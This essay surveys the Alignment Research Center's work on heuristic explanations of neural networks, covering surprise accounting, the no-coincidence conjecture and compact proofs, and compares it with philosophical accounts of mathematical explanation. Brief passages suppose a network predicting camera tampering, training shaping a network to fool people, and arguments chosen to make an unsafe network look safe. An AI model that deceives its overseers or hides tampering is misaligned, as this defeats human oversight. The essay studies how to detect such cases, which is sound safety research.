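The computer proof of the four-color theorem covers every case without showing why all the cases succeed. Developers learn even less from testing a neural network, because they usually can't test every case. They run the network on a large set of examples, see that it does well, and assume it will keep doing so. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that this method deals poorly with failures too rare to appear in tests, new kinds of input, and answers that a network gives "for an unexpected reason".

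Suppose a network predicts what a camera will show. It may predict a smiling face either because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The prediction is the same either way, but someone who knew why the network normally predicts smiling faces might notice that the usual reason was missing this time. Researchers call the goal of detecting such cases mechanistic anomaly detection.

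The three authors proposed it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment. ARC wants to explain network behavior, meaning a stated fact about a network's outputs over some set of inputs, such as its accuracy. Interpretability research describes the inside of a network in terms people can understand, but some networks may not work in an understandable way. Another existing approach is to prove facts about the network, but even simple facts about small networks may have no proof of manageable length. ARC proposes heuristic arguments instead. A computer could process these as it does a formal proof, without any human needing to follow them, but their conclusions would stay open to revision.

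### A circuit that always outputs 0

ARC often studies circuits, which are calculations built from simple steps on 0s and 1s. A very small one is

(x XOR y) AND (x AND y).

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND outputs 1 when both are 1. Suppose x and y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and someone wants to know how often the whole circuit outputs 1.

The left part is 1 half the time and the right part is 1 a quarter of the time. Someone who knows of no relation between the parts can multiply these chances to estimate the chance that both are 1, which gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This estimate uses the presumption of independence, the rule that two quantities are treated as unrelated until there is an argument that they are related.

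The estimate is wrong. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the left part gives 0, 1, 1, 0 and the right part gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The two parts are never both 1, so the circuit always outputs 0. Checking these four cases proves the result by brute force.

A better argument is that the left part is 1 only if x and y differ, while the right part is 1 only if they are equal, so the two parts are never both 1. This corrects the estimate from 1/8 to 0 and explains why the output is always 0. The argument is also a proof, but unlike the table, it still works if x and y are the outputs of a huge circuit. With 100 inputs, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The argument also shows what would happen if the circuit were different. For example, if the right part were x OR y, it would be 1 whenever the left part was, so the correct answer would be 1/2, not the 3/8 we would get by assuming independence.

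### Estimates that arguments can revise

ARC aims to develop a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, compare it to a program that checks proofs. A proof checker can't assess a statement until it receives a proof, while an estimator always gives a number. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. They add that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them.

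Some revisions are much larger. Fermat's last theorem implies that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. But treating "is a sum of two cubes" and "is a cube" as unrelated properties gives the estimate that solutions almost certainly exist, though very sparsely. Christiano and colleagues explain that an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and that a more careful analysis shows every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. The same kind of estimate does well on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers, while the estimate is that it has infinitely many, very far apart. Mathematicians found some in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

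Making such reasoning exact is hard. Suppose that X, Y and Z each average 0, their squares each average 1, and the products XY and YZ each average 0.9. Nobody has calculated the average of XZ, so an estimator might presume that it is 0. The average of (X – 2Y + Z)² would then be

1 + 4 + 1 – 3.6 – 3.6 + 0 = –1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Since X and Z are both closely related to Y, they must also be related to each other, and a better guess for the average of XZ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In this case the repair is easy, but Christiano and colleagues found no general one. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of no estimator with all six.

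### Inductive and deductive support

It is easier to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 by trying it on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues agree that a circuit outputting 1 on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked relation could undermine this evidence. But the test only gives evidence that something about the circuit makes it output 1, without showing what. They call this inductive support, in the everyday sense of generalizing from examples. Deductive support starts from the definition of the circuit and works forward to its outputs. A heuristic argument can be deductive in this sense without being a proof, because its only uncertain step is the presumption of independence.

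Suppose someone scrambles a circuit so that nobody can tell how it works, but leaves its outputs unchanged. Sampling works exactly as well as before, but a short proof about the outputs would require unscrambling the circuit. Results from test inputs chosen by some complicated fixed rule would explain no more than results from random ones, so the difference isn't due to chance.

Inductive and deductive reasoning also respond differently to the same observation. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, and a thousand randomly chosen terms all turn out to be 7. By inductive reasoning, the other terms are probably 7 as well. Purely deductive reasoning changes the estimates for only those thousand terms, so the estimate of the total hardly moves until someone finds a reason why the terms should be 7. A deductive estimator can therefore be far less accurate than sampling if nobody has found the right argument.

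Christiano and colleagues think that a proof explains by revealing the structure of a circuit, and that ruling out error is a separate benefit. If so, an argument that leaves room for error could explain just as well. They count a brute-force proof as an explanation, but a bad one. For a circuit with n inputs, such a proof has 2ⁿ steps, and each seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was meant to explain.

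### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* turns this idea into a score. It measures surprise in bits: an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event has 10. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

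The surprise of the explanation counts the circuit features that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior remains once those features are known. An explanation is better when the sum of the two is lower.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. It has two halves, each of which uses all eight inputs, and a final OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one half does. The score improves as one notices more of the structure:

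| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which slightly raises the chance of TRUE. The last pattern is that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

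Only the last explanation is a proof, but noticing the OR gate already removes more than half of the surprise. A researcher can also use the score to judge when to stop looking for structure. The circuit's designer chose the gates of one half at random and built the other half as its negation, so there was no further structure to find. If a network has only memorized unrelated facts, a list of them may have the lowest total, and ARC would accept that list as the explanation.

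The score depends on how one counts the alternatives. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit because the gate could only have been an AND or an OR. With four possible kinds of gate, it would have added 2. The difference hardly matters when the totals are 256 and 23, but it could matter when two explanations of a large network have similar scores. ARC hopes to write an explanation with adjustable numbers and let a computer tune them to minimize the total surprise, much as training tunes a network's weights, though someone would still have to choose the form of the explanation.

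### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A score for explanations is useful only if good explanations exist. ARC believes they do, because a trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and by Gowers's no-coincidence principle, something so unlikely should have a reason. To make this belief precise enough to refute, ARC stated a conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit has as many outputs as inputs and never gives the same output for two different inputs, so its output determines its input.

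ARC considers reversible circuits with 3n inputs, and takes as its "coincidence" the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 5 there are 15 inputs, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of their possible settings end in five zeros. If the circuit rearranged all the possible strings at random, each of these would have a 1/32 chance of giving an output that ends in five zeros. Treating them as independent, the chance that none does is

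(31/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about one in 100 trillion. For n = 10 it is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that there is a checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, written as a string of bits, and meets three conditions:

- Its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
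- For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the program accepts.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that the program accepts.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that the circuit always outputs 1, but a program could check that well enough without any explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with the new property, because an input that violates it can be too rare to find when n is large.

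The 1 percent allowance makes the conjecture weaker than the claim that NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has ARC's property is a coNP question, since one bad input is enough to show that it doesn't, and it is among the hardest in that class. If the program could never accept a circuit without the property, every accepted explanation would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC's program may make mistakes as long as it accepts no more than 1 percent of random circuits, so an explanation only has to make the property plausible.

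For example, suppose n = 5 and a circuit leaves the first five bits unchanged while scrambling the other ten with no discernible pattern. Whether an output ends in five zeros then depends only on the middle five bits of the input. There are 32 ways to violate the property instead of 1,024, and the chance that the circuit has the property rises to (31/32)³², or about 36 percent. Some circuits of this kind have the property by luck, and the program must accept them based only on the unchanged bits. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

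ARC suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks can be explained if the conjecture turned out to be false. The conjecture being true would be weaker evidence that they can be explained, because a program could meet all three conditions by using strings that don't describe the circuit's structure.

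Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, restate the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Such a network can replace a random circuit only if its outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in very wide networks this depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. The outputs are nearly independent if the function averages zero over inputs that follow a bell curve, as tanh does. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer, so they are not nearly independent.

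Their network has n inputs and n outputs, and the property is that no input made up of 1s and –1s makes all the outputs negative. The conditions on the checking program stay the same. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version is true, but the property as stated doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so a network should have one input that does this on average, and about 37 percent of networks should have none. The program would have to accept all of that 37 percent and still reject 99 percent of all networks. The property would be rarer if it concerned only half of the outputs. With n = 10, the chance that no input makes five chosen outputs all negative is again about (31/32)¹⁰²⁴.

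### The case for proof

Proofs about networks can avoid brute force. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time. The researchers studied one closely and found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight. Measurements confirmed that the others work the same way.

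They then wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for a network. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. This takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. Another strategy uses the separation of weighting and copying into different parts of the network. It examines only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes they come in the worst possible order. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent on average. Strategies that use still more of the mechanism need only about 2 million operations, but the best one listed guarantees only 70.2 percent.

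Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. They measured understanding by how much of the network's behavior a proof leaves unexplained. They also found suggestive evidence that, among proofs of similar length, a more faithful understanding gives a tighter guarantee. *Compact proofs* can therefore be used to test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for explanations found by any method. The proof's length shows how simple the explanation is, and the tightness of the guarantee shows how accurate it is. On this approach, a good explanation makes a good proof possible, so researchers don't have to choose between explaining and proving.

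The difficulty is the gap between 70.2 and 99.92 percent. Any simple account of a network leaves out small irregularities with no known pattern. A proof has to allow for them all combining in the worst way, even if they nearly cancel in practice. This allowance can grow with each part of the network until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported this research but concluded that guarantees for large networks are unworkable. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network for ARC, roughly following the 95.3 percent proof but estimating the irregularities instead of assuming the worst. ARC says the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

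That is an advantage, but proofs have one too, because a valid proof, unlike a valid heuristic argument, can't make anyone's beliefs less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or –1 and nobody knows which, so the best guess for A + B + C is 0. Learning that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both –1, the true total is –1, so the guess has become less accurate. Christiano and colleagues show that someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can do this repeatedly, and that having two opponents argue against each other doesn't always prevent it. A developer who wants a network to look safe has a motive to pick arguments this way.

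### Competing with random sampling

For several years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no clear standard for judging whether its estimates were good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose someone estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. According to the principle, every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that takes about as long as those N runs and whose error is no larger. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the list of its weights.

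An early version of ARC's requirement allowed the explanation to state the answer, so ARC now requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, all with the same explanation. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but it roughly means deductive, so the estimator can't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If a network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can predict this.

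ARC accepts this handicap because it hopes to estimate the chance of rare failures much better than sampling can. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

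The principle has held in several simple cases. By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a mechanistic algorithm that matches sampling at estimating what share of directions in space lie on the chosen side of each of a set of random planes. ARC had also extended the method to random logical formulas. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers, as among the best results. For random weights, the algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. It calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations in each layer from those in the layer before, and ignores correlations that would take too long to track.

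Networks with random weights haven't learned anything, however, so these results don't yet explain learned behavior. ARC has made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It doesn't expect the same algorithm to work there, because the correlations that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that matter.

According to the overview, ARC doesn't have a single nontrivial example in which it fully understands how to find the structure in a network and pass it to an estimator, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything except its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

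Real inputs raise a different problem, since no one can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts by sampling. It treats the network differently because training has shaped the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, which is not true of the world's data.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has made the least progress. Nobody has turned the idea of a network doing well "for the wrong reasons" into a precise conjecture, and the overview's author can't say how a detector would work. ARC has mostly put anomaly detection aside while it tries to explain why networks do well.

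## Do the accounts support separating explanation from proof?

ARC treats explaining a network's behavior and proving facts about it as different tasks. The philosophers' accounts of mathematical explanation also separate explaining from proving, but their authors were thinking about theorems, so what these accounts imply for networks is a matter of inference. On four questions they divide as follows:

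| Account | Does every proof explain? | Can something explain without proving? | Must a human be able to follow it? | Can it be as large as the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence view | No | Perhaps | No | Yes, if the behavior depends on what it cites |
| Unification view | No | No | No | Yes, if it uses few patterns |
| Salience view | No | A theorem can, if it has a suitable proof | No, but people decide what needs explaining | Perhaps, if it treats the inputs alike |
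| Understanding view | No | Yes | Yes, on most versions | Not for human readers |
| ARC | Yes, but some explain badly | Yes | No | Yes |

It is also unclear whether a trained network's success needs an explanation of this kind at all, since developers trained the network to succeed.

### Whether every proof explains

According to *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* (2023), a proof can show that a result is true and still leave a "nagging question" of why. Nearly all the accounts agree, but DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, allows that any proof gives some sort of reason. For example, a teacher can't divide 83 students into smaller groups of equal size, because 83 is prime. A proof that tries every group size still explains, in a way, why some groups are smaller than others.

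DeDeo still denies that every proof gives a *good* reason. Suppose some even number a thousand digits long were not the sum of two primes. One could prove this by subtracting each smaller prime from it and showing that the result is never prime, but the proof would take at least 10⁹⁹⁵ steps. Christiano and colleagues also count brute-force proofs as bad explanations.

D'Alessandro and Lehet separate explanation from proof more sharply. In their view, the computer proof of the four-color theorem meets none of the aims that can make a proof explanatory. It uses only tools from graph theory, it is far from clear, it rules out counterexamples without giving a positive ground for the theorem, and it doesn't make it any less mysterious why the number is four.

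If brute-force proofs are bad explanations, then counting a network's correct answers already explains its accuracy, and explaining differs from proving only in degree. If they are not explanations at all, the difference is one of kind. Mathematicians' judgments could help settle this, but the experiment in which 38 mathematicians compared pairs of proofs can't, because they were only asked which proof explained better. Letting them answer "neither explains" would show whether they think some proofs don't explain at all. ARC's research doesn't depend on the outcome, since the count is a poor explanation at best.

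### Whether something can explain without proving

Steiner, Kitcher and Lange offer little help here because they mostly try to say which proofs explain. A test for explanatory proofs can't show whether anything besides a proof explains. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro argues that philosophers have taken for granted that mathematical explanation essentially involves explanatory proofs. He calls this assumption "proof chauvinism" and thinks mathematical practice refutes it.

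One of his examples comes from a book by Eli Maor, who states this theorem without proof: a whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when each prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 occurs an even number of times in its factorization. Maor writes that this theorem explains why 12 is not a sum of two squares, since 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, which contains only one 3. He is presumably not using "the theorem explains" as shorthand for "the proof explains", because then he would have pointed out what is illuminating about the proof, and he doesn't give one.

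Galois is a more important case. Mathematicians credit him with explaining why some equations have no solution formula, yet his proofs were obscure and full of gaps. If only an explanatory proof can explain, he may have explained nothing, and we would have to decide which later version of the proof was the first to explain the result. D'Alessandro thinks Galois's theorems, not his proofs, provided the explanation, and finds that mathematicians describe Galois's achievement this way.

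Lange agrees that a theorem can explain its instances, but only if it has a proof that treats them all alike. D'Alessandro objects that some theorems explain facts that are not instances of them. For example, x⁴ – 1 factors into (x – 1)(x + 1)(x² + 1). This explains why its roots (1, –1, i and –i) don't all have the same algebraic properties, but that fact isn't an instance of the factorization.

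He also objects that mathematicians expect some unproved statements to explain things if they are true. One example is Hadwiger's conjecture, which was open when he wrote and concerns diagrams of points joined by lines. Suppose that deleting parts of a diagram and merging joined points can never produce t + 1 points that are all joined to each other. The conjecture is that t colors are then enough to give joined points different colors. The case t = 4 is equivalent to the four-color theorem, and the graph theorist Paul Seymour discusses the conjecture as part of a search for the theorem's "real" reason.

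It is doubtful that mathematicians would still regard the conjecture as explanatory if it had no proof of the kind Lange requires, though D'Alessandro thinks they would. Suppose that each value of t needed its own unrelated proof, and that the proof for t = 4 was the familiar computer check. The conjecture would then be only a list of unconnected facts, including the four-color theorem, and it is hard to see how it could explain any of them. Lange may well be right that a general truth explains its instances only if something unifies them. But people can offer such a truth as an explanation before anyone has found the unifying proof.

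This is not yet enough for ARC, because in each of these cases the explaining fact and other accepted facts imply the fact they explain. For example, if the theorem about squares is true, 12 can't be a sum of two squares. A heuristic argument is weaker, because its conclusion may be false even if all its premises about a network are true.

Many philosophers accept explanations of this weaker kind in science. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument from general laws. Critics objected that improbable events also have explanations. Michael Scriven added that someone who knocks over an ink bottle can explain the stain on the carpet without citing any laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wesley Salmon persuaded many philosophers that explanations need not be arguments. D'Alessandro remarks that the problem about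 probability doesn't arise in mathematics. It doesn't arise for proofs, but ARC's estimates involve probability, so the case against requiring deduction may apply to them too.

D'Alessandro's later paper, *Unrealistic Models in Mathematics* (2022), supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that mathematicians gain understanding from Cramér's model, the basic random model of the primes, without gaining an explanation. Number theorists don't call the model explanatory, and the actual primes don't depend on the properties of a randomly chosen set.

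This seems right about the simple model but less so about its corrected versions. One correction relies on the rule that subtracting a prime other than 3 from a multiple of 3 never leaves another multiple of 3. That is a fact about the actual primes, and the random model adds only the presumption that nothing else interferes. A heuristic argument about a network similarly combines facts about the network's structure with a presumption about everything else. On the dependence view, the structure can explain the behavior but the presumption can't, because the presumption reflects what people know and not what the behavior depends on. If that view is right, a heuristic argument explains the behavior only to the extent that it relies on the structure.

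DeDeo considers separating reasons from proofs on other grounds. If NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe, many logical truths have no proof that is reasonably short compared with the statement. Any good reasons for these truths would have to be something other than short proofs. DeDeo suggests the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example, because its many unexpected consequences in other fields might count as a reason for it to be true. But consequences are a reason to believe a statement, not a reason why it is true. Similarly, the fact that the planets don't twinkle is a reason to believe they are near, but it doesn't explain why they are near.

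DeDeo sees a drawback in separating explanation from proof, since mathematicians have little use for a lemma they can't prove. This drawback would not affect ARC, because an estimate of how often a network fails is useful without a proof. Whether such estimates also explain depends partly on how mathematicians use the word "explain". Researchers could ask mathematicians to compare heuristic arguments with proofs of the same statements. If mathematicians sometimes judged the heuristic argument more explanatory, that would be good evidence that explaining doesn't require proving.

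### Whether a human must be able to follow the explanation

How satisfactory an explanation is depends on its audience. *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* lists a class, a certain student, a colleague, the mathematical community, and oneself as audiences. For the Alignment Research Center, the audience is an algorithm. The Center expects the structure of networks to be far too complex in general for people to understand fully, and imagines explanations that people might find as incomprehensible as the network itself.

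The dependence view allows this, because what a result depends on has nothing to do with who can read about it. Kitcher's theory also seems to allow it, since a derivation belongs to the explanatory store because of the patterns it follows, however long it is. On Lange's view, people must notice the feature that calls for an explanation, such as a network's high accuracy, but they don't obviously have to follow every step.

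The understanding view is the main obstacle, but D'Alessandro and Lehet note that its supporters can identify an explanation with information that "could, typically would, or actually does" produce understanding. On the weakest version ("could"), an argument might explain something no human has yet understood, as long as some possible reader would understand it.

Supporters would then have to decide whether a program counts as a reader. Students show they understand the pairing proof by using it to add up the odd numbers, and ARC tests its algorithm similarly, by asking randomly chosen questions about the network. If answering new questions is good evidence that a student understands, a skeptic who says the program only calculates needs to explain why the same evidence doesn't count for a program.

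This dispute is largely about the word "explanation", so it is more useful to ask what someone needs the explanation for. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a program that detects when the usual reason for a network's output is missing. But a bank that has to tell applicants why its network refused them a loan needs reasons they can understand.

### Rating explanations of networks

Most research on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the steps by which a network produces its outputs, aims to provide explanations for people. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, starts with a case in which two teams analyzed how a network learned the same group theory task. Both teams' explanations looked sound, but they described incompatible mechanisms.

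Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. These virtues include accuracy, simplicity, unification and success on new data, and are drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

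Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

log P(data given E) – complexity of E.

This closely resembles ARC's surprise accounting. The first term, with its sign reversed, measures the surprise that remains given the explanation, and the second corresponds to the surprise of the explanation itself. So an explanation is hard to vary when no small change would lower the total surprise.

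Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these virtues to rate four methods:

- **Clustering** sorts inputs or internal states into groups and predicts the network's behavior from a typical member of each. It traces no causal chain, so it fails one of the conditions for validity.
- **Sparse autoencoders** describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The descriptions can be accurate, but they are too easy to vary. Researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, and some features hardly affect what the network does.
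- **Circuit analysis** looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. It traces causes well, but researchers usually study each circuit separately, with no general laws about which circuits to expect.
- **Compact proofs** come out best because they directly reward both accuracy and simplicity, and they are the only method to get even partial credit for general laws.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because compact proofs test explanations that other methods have found. The ratings also rest on two people's judgment, though they published their rubric. They complain more broadly that much interpretability research describes networks without explaining them. They compare cataloguing a network's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

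Their formula for unification has a flaw that matters for proofs. It measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than separately:

log₂ (P(all the observations given E)/product of P(each observation given E)).

Suppose E is the hypothesis that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Each of three tosses then has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but the chance that all three do is also 1/2, not 1/8. This is 4 times what it would be if the tosses were independent, so E scores 2 bits for unification. But a proof makes everything it covers certain, so all the probabilities are 1 and the score is always 0. By this formula, a short argument that a circuit always outputs 0 unifies no more than a table of all its inputs. The formula therefore can't separate explanatory proofs from brute-force ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss this consequence,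 and it doesn't follow from their written rubric.

### Explanations as large as the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the complete record of a network's calculation on an input. This record is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input, and it meets all four of their conditions for a valid explanation. They still think it is a bad explanation, because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new.

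ARC's explanations may be about as long as the list of a network's weights, so they may not compress the network either. But they are not brute force in the usual sense of checking every case. Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and reads texts of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, so even an unreadably long explanation of 100 billion lines could not deal with them one by one.

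An example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows how an explanation can reduce brute-force checking without eliminating it. A circuit has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, but only the first ten affect its output. Purely by chance, it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 settings of those ten. The explanation is that the other 90 inputs don't matter, so the algorithm checks only those 1,024 settings instead of all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). ARC regards the 49 percent as randomness that has no explanation.

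Baker's criterion leads to the same division. He counts a truth as accidental if it has no unified proof, and nothing unifies the 1,024 results. For a large network, what matters under his criterion is the number of separate cases in the explanation, not its length. The network's accuracy is no great accident if 100 billion lines describe variations on a few hundred mechanisms, but it is close to an accident in Baker's sense if every line describes an unrelated fact, even though the explanation accounts for all of it. The number of cases may again depend on how someone writes the argument.

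In Kitcher's theory, too, patterns matter more than length, but the theory counts too much as explanation. "Multiply by the weights, add, and apply the activation function" is a pattern that yields every output of a vast range of networks. Unless Kitcher can exclude this pattern, complete records of calculations belong in the explanatory store, as Tarski's procedure seemed to. The unification view therefore gives some support to ARC's long explanations, but equal support to brute-force calculation.

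One way to judge a very long explanation would be to measure how often it reuses the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that language models use induction heads, components that help continue patterns from earlier in a text, for many different tasks. If most of an explanation consisted of components like these, it would unify the network's behavior despite its length. If almost every part applied to only a few inputs, it would be fair to call the explanation brute force.

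### Whether training already explains the success

ARC expects trained networks to have explanations because they make far fewer errors than random ones, which would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence. But training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so a low error rate should not surprise someone who knows how the network was trained. Training explains the success causally, and there may be no need for a further reason in the network's structure.

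A search through enough candidates can produce a match that has no further reason. Press searched through about five quadrillion pairs of formulas, so some pairs were bound to agree very closely. About one in 100 trillion random circuits with 15 inputs has the property in ARC's conjecture, so a search through several hundred trillion of them would probably find one that has it by luck.

ARC can reply that training explains why developers ended up with this network, but not why these weights produce these outputs. The link between weights and outputs is a mathematical fact, and would hold even if someone had typed in the same weights at random. Similarly, an audition explains why every member of a choir can sing a high C, but not how any of them does it. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that there is a structural reason to find. The circuit from the long search would also have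 its property because of its gates, but perhaps only a check of every case could show that it has the property.

Success on new examples is better evidence of structure. Suppose a network correctly judges whether a photograph shows a dog in 9,700 of 10,000 photographs that were not used in training. The chance of doing this well by tossing a coin is less than one in 10²⁴⁰⁰. Training could not have selected the network for these answers, so the new photographs must share something with the old ones that the network responds to. Press's formula has no comparable success, since there is no reason to expect its digits to keep matching those of π. But the photographs could share something unhelpful, such as the grass that dogs often stand on. The result is strong evidence that there is a reason for the network's success, but it does not show what the reason is or whether it will hold elsewhere.

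The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows some explanations to include how a model's weights were selected. It imagines a training procedure that tries many random sets of weights until it finds one whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. A program monitoring the search could record that the weights were an unlucky draw, and ARC would let the explanation include this record even though no short check of the weights could verify it. The record would make the estimate more accurate. On the dependence view, though, it would give a reason to believe the average is high without explaining why, so ARC's goal of accurate estimation differs here from the goal of explanation.

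Another objection is that Gowers limits his principles to natural statements, which don't depend on arbitrary constants, while a statement about one particular network depends on billions of them. DeDeo suggests that contemporary mathematicians keep modifying the objects they study until they can efficiently prove interesting facts about them. If so, mathematicians may find reasons so often partly because they choose objects that have them. Training modifies a network to reduce its errors, not to make facts about it easy to prove or explain, so their success in finding reasons is weaker evidence about networks.

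The best answer is to change the statement to "Networks trained in this way usually recognize dogs in new photographs." This does not refer to any particular weights, and people chose the task before training began. If many networks with different random starting points all succeed, it is very unlikely that each does so by a separate lucky accident. The 151 small networks that Gross and colleagues trained are encouraging because they all seem to work in the same way, but their task was very simple, and larger networks may be less uniform. It would count against ARC if researchers fully analyzed networks that did equally well on new inputs and found that every explanation of them amounted to a list of unrelated cases.
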